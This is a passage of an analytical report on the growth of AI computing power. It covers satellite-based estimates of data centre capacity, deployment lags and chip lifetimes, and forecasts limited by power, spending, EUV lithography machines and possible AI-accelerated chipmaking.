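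Permits and company statements help correct the estimates. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. It thinks about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some errors are larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so the model first gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

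SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so outsiders can't check it in detail against Epoch AI's. The two models' results differ. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI has Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana reaching one gigawatt first, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

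Epoch AI's database of frontier data centres began with 13 sites holding about 15% of the computing power delivered worldwide (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% across 86 sites (*AI data centers*), and by 3 December the estimate was 46%. The 90% interval for the December estimate runs from 30% to 79%, so the rise since September is well within the error.

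A rough calculation in watts gives a similar answer. By 30 November Epoch AI listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or about 9 gigawatts of chips at the 1.74 factor. If the rated watts sold each quarter kept doubling every year after autumn 2025, all chips sold by the end of August 2026 would total about 23 gigawatts, and the 99 sites would hold 40% of them. The share should be slightly higher in H100e than in watts, because the database mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later, with newer chips.

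Most of the chips that nobody has located are in use. Many are in older buildings, in sites under 100 megawatts or outside the United States. China is especially hard to cover. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest site. That is roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100e, less than Huawei makes in a quarter.

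### The deployment lag

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, told investors in May 2025 that it took about three months to go from delivery to revenue. By late 2025 it said "within weeks". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses this lag as a guide to how many of the chips sold were running. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two.

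With steady growth, the share of all chips sold that are running depends only on the lag and the growth rate:

share running = (yearly growth factor)^(−lag in years)

If the total number of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, 93% of them are running when the lag between sale and operation is one month, 80% when it is three months and 63% when it is six months. Even short delays have a large effect when most of the stock is new.

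CoreWeave's figure of "weeks" is probably too short for the whole market. CoreWeave counts from when the hardware arrives, but Nvidia may record a sale earlier, for example when it ships GPUs to a server maker that still has to build them into servers. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and a building's first operation, to allow for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Chips can arrive after part of that work is complete, so they may wait less than 150 days. Epoch AI's reference case, a lag of about one quarter between sale and use, lies between the two figures but is still an assumption.

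When sales grow steadily, a constant lag doesn't affect the growth rate, because the running chips follow the sold chips a few months behind, but a change in the lag does. If sales grew 2.5 times a year while the lag went from three months to six, the running stock would grow only 2.0 times that year. If the lag fell from three months to one, the running stock would grow 2.9 times.

Company accounts can show early whether chips are waiting longer for buildings. CoreWeave records equipment that isn't yet in service as "construction in progress". In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $6.8 billion on capital projects while this balance stayed roughly unchanged, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The company must therefore have put about as much into service as it added. If chips were waiting longer across the industry, balances like this one would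 be rising faster than spending.

### Growth at the largest sites

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, since Colossus 1 opened in Memphis in the late summer of 2024. The record for IT power has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. Computing power per watt has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, which matches the improvement in the energy efficiency of leading chips.

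Colossus 1 held the record for the largest AI data centre in September 2024, with 100,000 H100e. The record then passed to sites owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and stood at 760,000 in May 2026. Doubling every seven months would bring it to about 1.4 million by the end of November. At that point Colossus 2, the newer Memphis site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had an estimated 1.475 million.

In June 2026 Epoch AI also published projections with dates for individual sites, and comparing them with its November estimates shows how well construction kept to schedule.

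| Site | Owner or operator | IT power, 30 November | H100e, 30 November | H100e projected in June for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1.1 million |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1.0 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 820,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1.0 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 740,000 |
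| Cedar Rapids | QTS | not in the top five | below 769,000 | 990,000 |

Four of the six sites were on or ahead of schedule. The estimate for Prometheus had barely changed since late May, and Cedar Rapids, which was due to open with nearly a million H100e in mid-November, was missing from the top five. Either could be due to a revised estimate rather than a construction delay, because Epoch AI's own models produce both columns. New Carlisle has more electrical power than Abilene but less computing power, because its Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt than Blackwells.

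The largest sites are a poor guide to the total. The largest site's share of all H100e sold was about 2% in September 2024 and 2.4% in mid-2026, so a small part of its growth came from concentrating chips in one place. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site, whether or not a network joins them.

Planned sites fall short of the power trend. The largest site listed in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts when complete in the second quarter of 2028. If the record for a single site kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2, it would be above 4 gigawatts by then. But the list leaves out projects that haven't broken ground, and a site can take from one year to more than three and a half years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt.

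*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an earlier study, measured the same kind of growth over a longer period. It collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened. The performance of these 57 grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of about 1.6. Each year, power needs doubled and hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9.

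AI chips in general improved at 16-bit arithmetic by roughly 1.4 times a year. Performance per chip in leading systems grew faster, probably because those systems use the best chips instead of average ones. The study's dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power and had little information on Google's TPUs.

The largest sites now seem to be growing faster than the study's trend. Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips in March 2025, and growth of 2.5 times a year from there would give a little under a million H100e by November 2026, about two thirds of the estimate for Colossus 2. The comparison is imperfect because the study fitted its trend to the top ten systems and measured 16-bit performance. The study also found that company-owned systems had grown faster than publicly owned ones, at 2.7 times a year compared with 1.9.

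### How long chips stay in service

An operator may stop using a chip because it breaks or because a newer one would earn more in its place. Epoch AI estimates that this usually happens after three to six years.

So far, few operators seem to be replacing chips. At a UBS conference in late 2025, an analyst asked Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, whether almost everything the company shipped was adding to the installed base. She agreed and said that "most of the installed base still stays there", according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amkor, Arista @ UBS Tech Conference*. Her answer is limited evidence that GPUs last a long time, because most of the base was less than two years old and would still have been in place even if GPUs lasted only three years. Nvidia also has less direct knowledge of what its customers switch off than of what it ships.

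Older chips are a better test. CoreWeave said that its average prices for the A100, H100 and H200 all rose in the first quarter of 2026. The A100 dates from 2020, and an owner has reason to keep it running as long as the rent covers electricity and upkeep. CoreWeave borrows against its hardware, so it has an incentive to emphasize how well old GPUs hold their value. But Epoch AI also reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% across the industry in the first months of 2026.

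The same question is behind a dispute over company accounts. A company that buys $30 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years records an expense of $5 billion a year. Over three years, it would record $10 billion a year and report a lower profit. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused large technology companies of spreading the cost over too many years. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The worry is that new chips arrive so fast that old ones lose their value years before the accounts show it.

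Analysts at Alpine Macro, a research firm, gave three reasons why they thought this fear was overstated. First, they argued that software written for new chips also speeds up old ones, and that an A100 now performs two to three times as well as at launch. Second, they argued that serving requests seldom needs the latest hardware, so a larger number of older chips can do the job, and that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full use. Third, they expected Chinese buyers to absorb older chips, partly through the black market.

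Alpine's reasons are good evidence that old chips will keep running, but Burry's complaint is about what those chips are worth. A fully used chip can still earn much less than the accounts assume if newer chips push down the price of the work it does. Rental prices in 2026 support Alpine for now, but they result from a shortage that better supply could end. The full use of Google's old TPUs is also better evidence of demand than of reliability, because it covers only the chips that had not broken.

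Retiring old chips has little effect yet on the number of chips running. Removing every chip sold before October 2023 would lower the June 2026 stock by about 3%, whereas a one-quarter deployment lag lowers it by about 20%.

### When power and buildings set the pace

At the pace of the third quarter of 2025, a year's chips would have a total rated power of 8.5 gigawatts and need roughly 18 to 21 gigawatts of data centre capacity. That is about as much as all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database could draw in November 2026, and nearly twice New York City's peak demand. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* concluded in 2025 that power would probably be the main limit on the growth of the largest systems. If the trend it found continued, the largest system would need 9 gigawatts at a single site by 2030.

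Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, already answers questions about capacity in gigawatts instead of chips. He said in late 2025 that the company had added 3.8 gigawatts in a year and would double its total by the end of 2027. That doubling would take a little over two years, while the rated watts of AI chips sold double every year. But Amazon's total includes ordinary servers, so its AI capacity may be growing faster.

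Construction delays can hold back a company that already has customers and chips. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion because a data centre developer was behind schedule, according to Fortune (2025). The affected customer agreed to later delivery and a longer contract, so CoreWeave expected to keep the full value of the deal. By the first quarter of 2026 it was running just over 1 gigawatt of capacity and had contracts for more than 3.5 gigawatts, most of which it expected to have online by the end of 2027.

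Announced power is a much worse guide to future capacity than power under contract. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts and that half of those will reach their planned power, so operators will use 25% of the planned total. This leaves out the power used by sites that open but stay below their planned size, so the true share could be somewhat higher even if both estimates are right. Many of the proposals were also new, since the giant sites announced in 2025 had twice the power demand of those announced in 2024.

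Some developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. The Abilene site, for example, has gas turbines next to the data centre. Cleanview tracks such projects through air-quality permits, which often name the turbine model and its capacity, so a permit can be better evidence of a real power plan than a press release that only states an intention. Cleanview also uses satellite images to check whether construction has begun.

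These delays don't yet seem to limit the world total. In late 2026 memory makers were sold out and TSMC had no spare wafers, so if one company couldn't house a chip, another with a finished building would probably have bought it. This suggests that power and construction mostly determine which companies can run new chips and when, while chip supply determines the overall pace. That would change if finished buildings became scarcer than chips everywhere at once, and the first signs would probably be unsold stock or longer installation times.

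A general power shortage would also lead operators to retire old chips sooner. An operator with no spare electricity could get about 2.6 times the computing power from the same supply by replacing A100s with B200s. As long as new chips are scarcer than power, an operator does better to put its B200s in a new building and leave the A100s running.

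## Forecasts of how fast production can grow from here

Sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Forecasts of future growth start from different limits, including how quickly suppliers can make more and better chips, how much money buyers can raise, and how many lithography machines factories can get. One group of researchers expects AI to speed up chipmaking. The forecasts are similar for 2027 but differ widely by 2030.

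### Better chips and more of them

Romeo Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a detailed prediction in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Dean treated growth in output as the product of two trends, the performance of a given area of silicon and the total area that factories turn into AI chips:

growth in H100e made per year = 1.35 (performance per area) × 1.65 (area) ≈ 2.2

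He rounded this to 2.25, a pace that would take the world's stock from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to about 100 million at the end of 2027.

The 1.35 figure is a historical trend from Epoch AI, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected a Rubin GPU to do six times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, using 2.4 times as much silicon. That is 2.5 times as many operations per second per unit of area after three years, or growth of about 1.35 times a year.

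Dean based the 1.65 on packaging and memory. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 1.6 times a year, and SK Hynix projected that demand for its HBM would grow at the same rate. Dean expected both companies to double output each year instead, because both had expanded about 2.5 times in 2024. He then divided by 1.2 because the newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, which brought his estimate back close to the suppliers' own figures.

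Part of the forecast can now be checked against the sales data. The right-hand column below uses Epoch AI's January 2026 table for the first row and its later revisions for the rest.

| | Dean's forecast (H100e) | Sales data (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, March 2025 | 10 million | 9.6 million |
| Production in 2025 | 11 million | 13.7 million |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20.5 million |
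| Production in 2026 | 25 million | 11.4 million in the first half |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 45 to 50 million, extrapolated |
| Stock, end of 2027 | 100 million | |

The lower end of the 2026 extrapolation assumes that production stayed flat after June, and the upper end assumes growth of 2.5 times a year. Dean's starting point was almost right, but he underestimated 2025 production by about a fifth. The comparison slightly overstates actual production relative to his forecast because he counted only chips with at least a quarter of an H100's performance, while Epoch AI also counts weaker ones, such as the H20 and the TPU v5e.

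Dean underestimated the growth in silicon area and overestimated the growth in computing power per unit of area. The four large American designers used 2.2 times as many advanced processor wafers in 2025 as in 2024, well above the 1.65 he expected for silicon area. Output in H100e grew by a factor of 2.7, so computing power per wafer rose by a factor of only about 1.2. The wafer figure leaves out Chinese makers, but they are too small to change it much.

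His discount for difficult manufacturing seems to have caused part of the error. Packaging and HBM supply both nearly doubled in 2025, close to the growth he had assumed before applying the discount. AI designers also took a much larger share of the world's HBM, which they can't do a second time, so 1.65 may fit 2027 better than 2025.

Even with slower growth, the stock will probably reach 100 million H100e by about the end of 2027. It was roughly 32 million in June 2026, and factories had made about 6.3 million in the quarter before. Production would have to grow by a factor of only 1.9 a year for the stock to reach Dean's total by then. If production grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the stock would pass 100 million in October 2027 and end the year at about 123 million. If production stayed flat, the stock would reach only 70 million by the end of 2027.

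Dean's forecast for wafers has held up less well. He estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre output in 2023, and that even yearly doubling would take them to no more than about 40% by 2027. Their share was only about 10% in 2025, yet TSMC had no wafers to spare by late 2026 because other customers were using the rest. Dean did expect wafers to become the limit after 2027, with chip area then growing 1.25 times a year and computing power about 1.7 times. The shortage suggests that this slowdown could start sooner.

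Dean also underestimated how much electricity the chips would need. He assumed that an H100e needed 750 watts of data-centre power in 2025, including cooling and other overheads. The chips sold by September 2025 were rated at about 660 watts per H100e, or roughly 1,300 watts with the rest of the data centre. He expected 100 million H100e to need 62 gigawatts, but they would need about 100 gigawatts if every chip sold after September 2025 were as efficient as a B200. Rubin chips will need less power per H100e, though buyers have already installed many Blackwells. Power could therefore start to limit the world total earlier than his forecast implies.

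### How much buyers can spend

Dean expected spending on AI data centres to reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI capital spending would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. The two figures may not cover exactly the same spending, but spending seems to have run about a year ahead of Dean's forecast, while the number of chips was only a little ahead.

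Epoch AI used spending to make its own rough forecast. The largest cloud companies had been raising capital spending by about 70% a year and had announced similar growth for 2026, and AI chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year:

1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times as much new computing power a year

Epoch AI widened this forecast to between 2 and 3 times, partly because the world's stock of AI computing power had tripled in 2025 on 70% more spending. Production grew 2.7 times that year, so each dollar spent must have bought about 1.6 times as much computing power. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this, since its compute revenue per H100-equivalent fell sharply with the switch to Blackwell. Since 2023, computing power per dollar has risen by an average of about 36% a year. A constant 30% a year is therefore a fair average, but it understates growth when a new chip generation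 arrives and overstates it in the years between.

The harder question in Epoch AI's argument is how long spending can keep multiplying. The table starts from $1 trillion in 2026 and assumes that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year.

| Growth in H100e per year | Growth in spending required | Spending in 2028 | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | none | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
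| 2.2× | 1.7× | $2.9 trillion | $8.4 trillion |
| 2.5× | 1.9× | $3.7 trillion | $13.7 trillion |
| 4× | 3.1× | $9.5 trillion | $90 trillion |

A trillion dollars is almost 1% of gross world product. With ordinary economic growth, the 2030 figure in the second row would be 6% or 7% of gross world product, and the 2030 figure in the last row would be most of it. The last row is the pace at which OpenAI's computing power grew through 2025. A single company can grow that fast by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which the world as a whole can't do. Epoch AI concluded that such growth could continue only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy.

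Capital sets no fixed limit on production, because investors will pay for more chips as long as the chips earn enough. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic's annual revenue of $20 billion relied on about $50 billion of hardware, or $2.50 for every dollar of yearly sales. At that ratio, $1 trillion of new hardware would need about $400 billion of extra yearly revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $21 billion in the first quarter of 2026. With four such quarters, Anthropic alone would supply about a fifth of the $400 billion. Some of the hardware also runs recommendation systems and other services that earn money separately. The required revenue looks possible for 2026, but in the second row of the table it would have to grow by 70% every year after that.

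Lower chip prices would help production grow. Nvidia sells its newest GPUs at a gross margin of about 75%, so a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for about $40,000. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the price would halve and the same money would buy twice as many chips. This would be a one-time gain, and it would happen only if factories could make the extra chips. Sellers have no reason to cut prices while supply is short.

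Memory prices, however, are rising, and Patel expected memory makers to double or triple them again. Memory made up 63% of the cost of producing AI chips in late 2025, so doubling its price would raise that cost by 63%. Nvidia could absorb the increase and let its margin fall from 75% to about 59%. If it kept its margin, the chip's price would also rise by 63%, which would cancel nearly two years of the usual improvement in value. In that case, spending could grow by 70% while the number of chips grew much less.

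Total revenue is a poor guide to chip output for the same reason. Electronics360's *Chip revenues to reach $2 trillion by 2027* (2026) reports a TechInsights forecast that total chip sales will double in a single year. That would show that buyers still have money in 2027, but part of the increase would come from higher memory prices.

If spending levelled off, production would keep growing, but more slowly. Suppose production had always grown 2.5-fold a year, then slowed to 1.3-fold a year, with all of that growth coming from chips that deliver more computing power per dollar. New production would still match the existing stock in about 11.5 months, compared with 9.1 months on the old trend. The next doubling of the stock would take about 17 months. A fall in investment would therefore take a year or more to show clearly in the available computing power.

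### How many lithography machines factories can get

Patel expects that by the end of the decade, a shortage of machines will limit chip production more than a shortage of money. Chip factories print the finest layers of a chip with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. He says ASML can make about 70 of them a year now and 80 next year, and will reach a little over 100 a year by 2030. These are SemiAnalysis's estimates, and ASML's own forecasts may differ.

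To turn machines into AI chips, Patel starts from one gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Rubin chips. It takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre processors, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre chips and 170,000 wafers of memory. A 3-nanometre wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times:

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

He puts the total at about 2 million once the other wafers are included, which implies roughly five passes for each memory wafer. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time:

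75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 591,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines for each gigawatt made per year

Patel rounds this to 3.5. Factories already have 250 to 300 EUV machines, and he expects about 700 by the end of the decade. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could make 200 gigawatts' worth a year, but he doesn't expect that to happen.

In the second quarter of 2026, AI chips were being made at a rate of about 25 million H100e a year, enough to fill roughly 25 gigawatts of data centres. The table below projects that rate forward in two ways. In the first, output doubles every year, as the rated watts of chips sold did in the year to September 2025. In the second, output grows 1.7-fold a year, the same pace as spending, because a dollar has recently bought about the same number of watts each year. The number of machines after 2027 is interpolated from Patel's figures.

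| End of | EUV machines | Limit if all make AI chips | Limit if half do | Output doubling yearly | Output growing 1.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 345 | 99 GW a year | 49 | 35 | 33 |
| 2027 | 425 | 121 | 61 | 71 | 55 |
| 2028 | 510 | 146 | 73 | 141 | 94 |
| 2029 | 610 | 174 | 87 | 283 | 160 |
| 2030 | 710 | 203 | 101 | 566 | 272 |

Patel said lithography would become the main limit in 2028 or 2029, which roughly matches the table. If AI chips can use half of the lithography machines, production reaches the limit during 2027 on the doubling path and during 2028 on the slower one. If they can use every machine, the dates move to early 2029 and 2030.

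The limit set by EUV machines still leaves room for production to grow. Going from 25 gigawatts a year in mid-2026 to 203 at the end of 2030 would mean growing 1.6 times a year. Computing power per watt has also been growing about 1.4 times a year, and if that continues, production measured in H100e would grow about 2.2 times a year. With half of the machines, it would grow 1.9 times a year. Both figures may be a little optimistic, because the estimate of 3.5 machines per gigawatt is for Rubin, and finer processes usually need more EUV passes per wafer.

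TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity would limit growth well before the world's total number of machines did. TSMC was making up to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in mid-2026, or 2.1 million a year. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would supply 38 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year if TSMC made no other 3-nanometre chips. AI output would pass that level in early 2027 if it doubled yearly and had all moved to Rubin. Keeping up that pace therefore depends on how fast TSMC opens its new 3-nanometre factories.

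Patel estimates that three and a half of ASML's machines cost $1.2 billion and make possible a gigawatt of finished data centre costing about $50 billion. Buyers could easily pay ASML much more, so he traces slow growth to its suppliers. Carl Zeiss makes the optics, which contain about 18 mirrors per machine, and perhaps fewer than a thousand specialists there do the work. Other parts come from California and Connecticut. Each company along the chain plans for less growth than its customers want because earlier chip booms ended badly. TSMC's chief executive supported part of this account in December 2026 when he blamed ASML and other toolmakers for delivering too few machines.

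The best objection to Patel's limit is probably that the machines will get faster. He left speed improvements out of his estimate for simplicity, though he said that ASML had more than doubled its machines' capabilities and was raising the light source's power from 500 watts to 1,000. If the 435 or so machines delivered from 2026 to 2030 averaged 50% more passes per hour, the limit would rise from 203 to about 265 gigawatts. At recent rates, that would allow only about five or six more months of growth.

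His answer about moving capacity from phones and PCs is less convincing. Patel said it was nearly impossible to shift more, because Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. But AI designers used only about 10% of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025. Their share of 3-nanometre lines is rising quickly, and they could still take a good deal of capacity on older lines. Patel's 200-gigawatt figure is also based on them taking all of it. Phone makers would have to pay more or make fewer phones, so the share AI designers get depends on how much AI companies are willing to pay.

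The interviewer asked why factories couldn't make AI chips on 7-nanometre lines, which can use older lithography machines. The A100, a 7-nanometre chip, does 16-bit arithmetic about a third as fast as the smaller version of Blackwell. Patel replied that arithmetic speed understates the difference. When serving large models such as DeepSeek's, Blackwell performs about 20 times as well as Hopper, mostly because of faster links between chips. But Hopper and Blackwell come from the same process family, so that gap shows how much design and networking matter, and a new 7-nanometre chip could include some of those improvements. Patel accepted that and thought companies might make such chips if desperate enough, but he expected the chips to draw more power and cost more per unit of useful work.

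Filling the 200 gigawatts would cost about $10 trillion a year at Patel's price per gigawatt. Spending that starts at $1 trillion in 2026 and grows 70% a year would reach that level only after 2030. If there are enough lithography machines to serve everyone who has the money, a shortage of capital could slow AI before a shortage of machines does. If AI gets half of the machines or less, the shortage of machines could slow it first.

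### AI that speeds up chipmaking

The limits described so far assume that people keep designing chips and building factories at about the usual speed. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could change that speed. They describe a chip technology loop, in which AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips run more AI, which does more research. They also describe a chip production loop, in which robots build and run the factories, and the extra chips help design better robots.

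Progress in such a loop speeds up if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. According to Davidson and colleagues, each doubling of spending on hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. They put the chance that the chip technology loop alone would keep accelerating at about 65%, and the chance for the chip production loop at about 80%. These odds apply after AI has fully automated the work, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the same odds but explains them only qualitatively, leaving the mathematics to later work. The odds are of little help in predicting when full automation will happen or what chip output will be in 2028.

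Factories can start printing new chip designs within weeks, according to Davidson and colleagues, but would take about 12 months to print as many chips as already exist. They took the 12 months from the doubling time of Nvidia's AI chip revenue. Based on the sales data, it would take nine or ten months if production keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. New factories take years to build, so Davidson and colleagues expect the production loop to start last.

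A new chip generally takes longer than a few weeks to become available in quantity. In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, Maximilian Negele studied the steps from tapeout, when designers hand a finished design to the factory, to mass production on existing manufacturing processes. He concluded that companies could probably shorten this period further if they were willing to spend more than is currently profitable. This suggests that companies accept some of the delay to save money. Designers might pay for the faster route if new chips became far more valuable, as they would when AI did the research.

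Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* puts the time from tapeout to production at 9 to 12 months if the first chips work. Nvidia announced Rubin's tapeout in August 2025 and began shipping the chip about a year later. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report that OpenAI took about 16 months to go from hiring the first engineers for its first chip, Jalapeño, in mid-2024 to tapeout, which they call extremely fast. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* discusses a claim of nine months for the same chip, probably counted from a later starting point, and stresses that work on testing, yields and software remained to be done between tapeout and gigawatt-scale production at the end of 2026. The whole process took a little over two years from the first hires, which is no shorter than the 18 to 24 months that *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*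 (2019) gave for going from the start of a chip project to installing the chips in a data centre.

AI and faster computing have already greatly shortened some steps. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said moving the company's library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard circuit cells to a new process used to take eight people about ten months. According to PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised*, a program trained by reinforcement learning now does it overnight on one GPU. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026) describes Nvidia's cuLitho software, which is up to 57 times faster than the usual processors at calculating the mask patterns that lithography machines project onto wafers.

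The whole process has sped up much less than these steps, because the remaining ones set the pace:

| Step | Time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| First hires to tapeout (Jalapeño) | about 16 months | AI design tools, fewer errors |
| Tapeout to mass production | 9 to 12 months | More spending, chips that work first time |
| Ordering an EUV machine | 12 to 18 months | More suppliers, faster assembly |
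| Building a leading-edge factory | 2 to 4 years | Building shells early, converting old lines |

Even if AI made the first step instantaneous, a new chip would still take most of a year to reach mass production, and errors can add to that. Zihao Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects worked on the first manufacturing attempt and 75% finished late. Fixing a mistake found after the masks are made usually requires a second tapeout and adds months of delay. Better checking before tapeout might therefore save more time than faster design. Wang warns against assuming that AI will automatically improve checking, because a system that writes both the design and its tests can repeat the same misunderstanding in each.

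A shorter cycle would make computing power grow faster even if the number of wafers grew no faster. If each generation of chips arrived after 18 months instead of 24 and improved performance per area by as much as before, the yearly gain in performance per area would rise from 1.35 to 1.49 times. With Dean's figure of 1.65 for yearly growth in area, computing power would grow about 2.5 times a year instead of 2.2. This requires TSMC to bring out new processes faster as well, since a new design on an old process gains less. Dean assumed a much smaller effect by the end of 2027. He raised the average chip's expected performance from 2.2 to 2.4 times an H100's for the same area, mostly because he thought AI would help design chips specialised for inference.

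The feedback argument is harder to make for factories. *The Industrial Explosion*, another Forethought paper, claims that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology if AI did all the thinking. But Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot output doubles only about every three years on average and can't rise much above its trend until new robot factories open. Precision gears limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times the present number.

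The most detailed reply is *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the United States. It considers what would happen if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed tomorrow. The engineer expects the yearly growth of advanced chip capacity to rise from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two or three years, but calls the final number a guess. Concrete would still need about a month to reach full strength, assembling and installing an EUV machine takes seven to nine months, and raising yields on a leading process has historically taken one to two years. Each experiment on a wafer can also take months. The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little because the most advanced factories already run automatically apart from repairs.

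After three years, growth of 18.2% would produce 11% more capacity than growth of 14%. These figures cover total capacity for 7-nanometre chips and finer. AI's computing power also grows when AI takes wafers from other products and when each wafer carries more computing power, and those two changes accounted for most of the growth in 2025. AI could speed up gains in computing power per wafer much sooner than it could build factories, so the Samsung engineer and Davidson and colleagues disagree less than their headlines suggest. The main open question is whether AI can replace trial production with simulation. The engineer doubts it, because thousands of steps interact in ways nobody can fully model.

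### What would separate the forecasts

The forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about wafers, money and EUV machines after 2027. The growth rates below are calculated from the figures above. The lithography rows start from output in watts that has grown by a factor of 1.7 a year through 2027.

| Assumption about the years after 2027 | Growth in H100e per year | Production in 2030 compared with 2027 |
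|---|---|---|
| Spending stays flat | 1.3× | 2.2× |
| Wafers limit growth in chip area to 1.25× (Dean) | 1.7× | 4.9× |
| AI gets half of all EUV machines | 1.7× | 4.9× |
| The same wafer limit, but new generations every 18 months | 1.9× | 6.5× |
| Spending keeps growing 70% a year | 2.2× | 10.6× |
| AI gets all EUV machines | 2.2× | 10.6× |

Whether production reaches Dean's total for the end of 2027 won't show which of these views is right. Most of the chips that determine the result will come from existing factories, and production needs to grow only 1.9-fold a year to reach the total.

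Chip output will slow if buyers run out of money or if factories run out of wafers or machines, and prices will help show which has happened. If money is short, rents for GPUs will fall and suppliers will start to offer discounts. If wafers or machines are short, rents will rise and suppliers will keep selling out years in advance. In 2026 the evidence pointed to a shortage of supply. The spending plans that the large cloud companies announce for 2027 and 2028 will also help, provided that analysts strip out the rise in memory prices. Growth well below 70% would support the argument that capital is the limit, especially if rents were also falling.

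ASML's yearly deliveries are a direct test of the lithography argument. Patel expects about 80 EUV machines in 2027. If ASML delivered well over 100 in 2028, his ceiling would be too low. The Samsung engineer has said that a jump from 65 machines to more than 200 within two years would change his mind about AI and manufacturing. Measured output per machine matters as much as the number delivered, since 100 faster machines can do the work of 150 older ones. The share of 3-nanometre wafers going to AI will show whether phone makers can keep their supply.

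The figures to watch for the feedback argument are the time between chip generations and the time from tapeout to volume shipments. Rubin took about a year to go from tapeout to first shipments, and Jalapeño will have taken roughly as long to reach volume production. If chips that tape out in 2027 reach customers in quantity within six months, or if far more than 14% of projects work on the first attempt, AI will have begun to shorten the slow steps as well as the fast ones.

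## How existing computing power is divided among users and uses

A company that needs more computing power than factories can deliver can also take chips from other users or from its own other work. The most it could gain this way depends on how much of the existing stock is already used for the same purpose.

### The five largest developers

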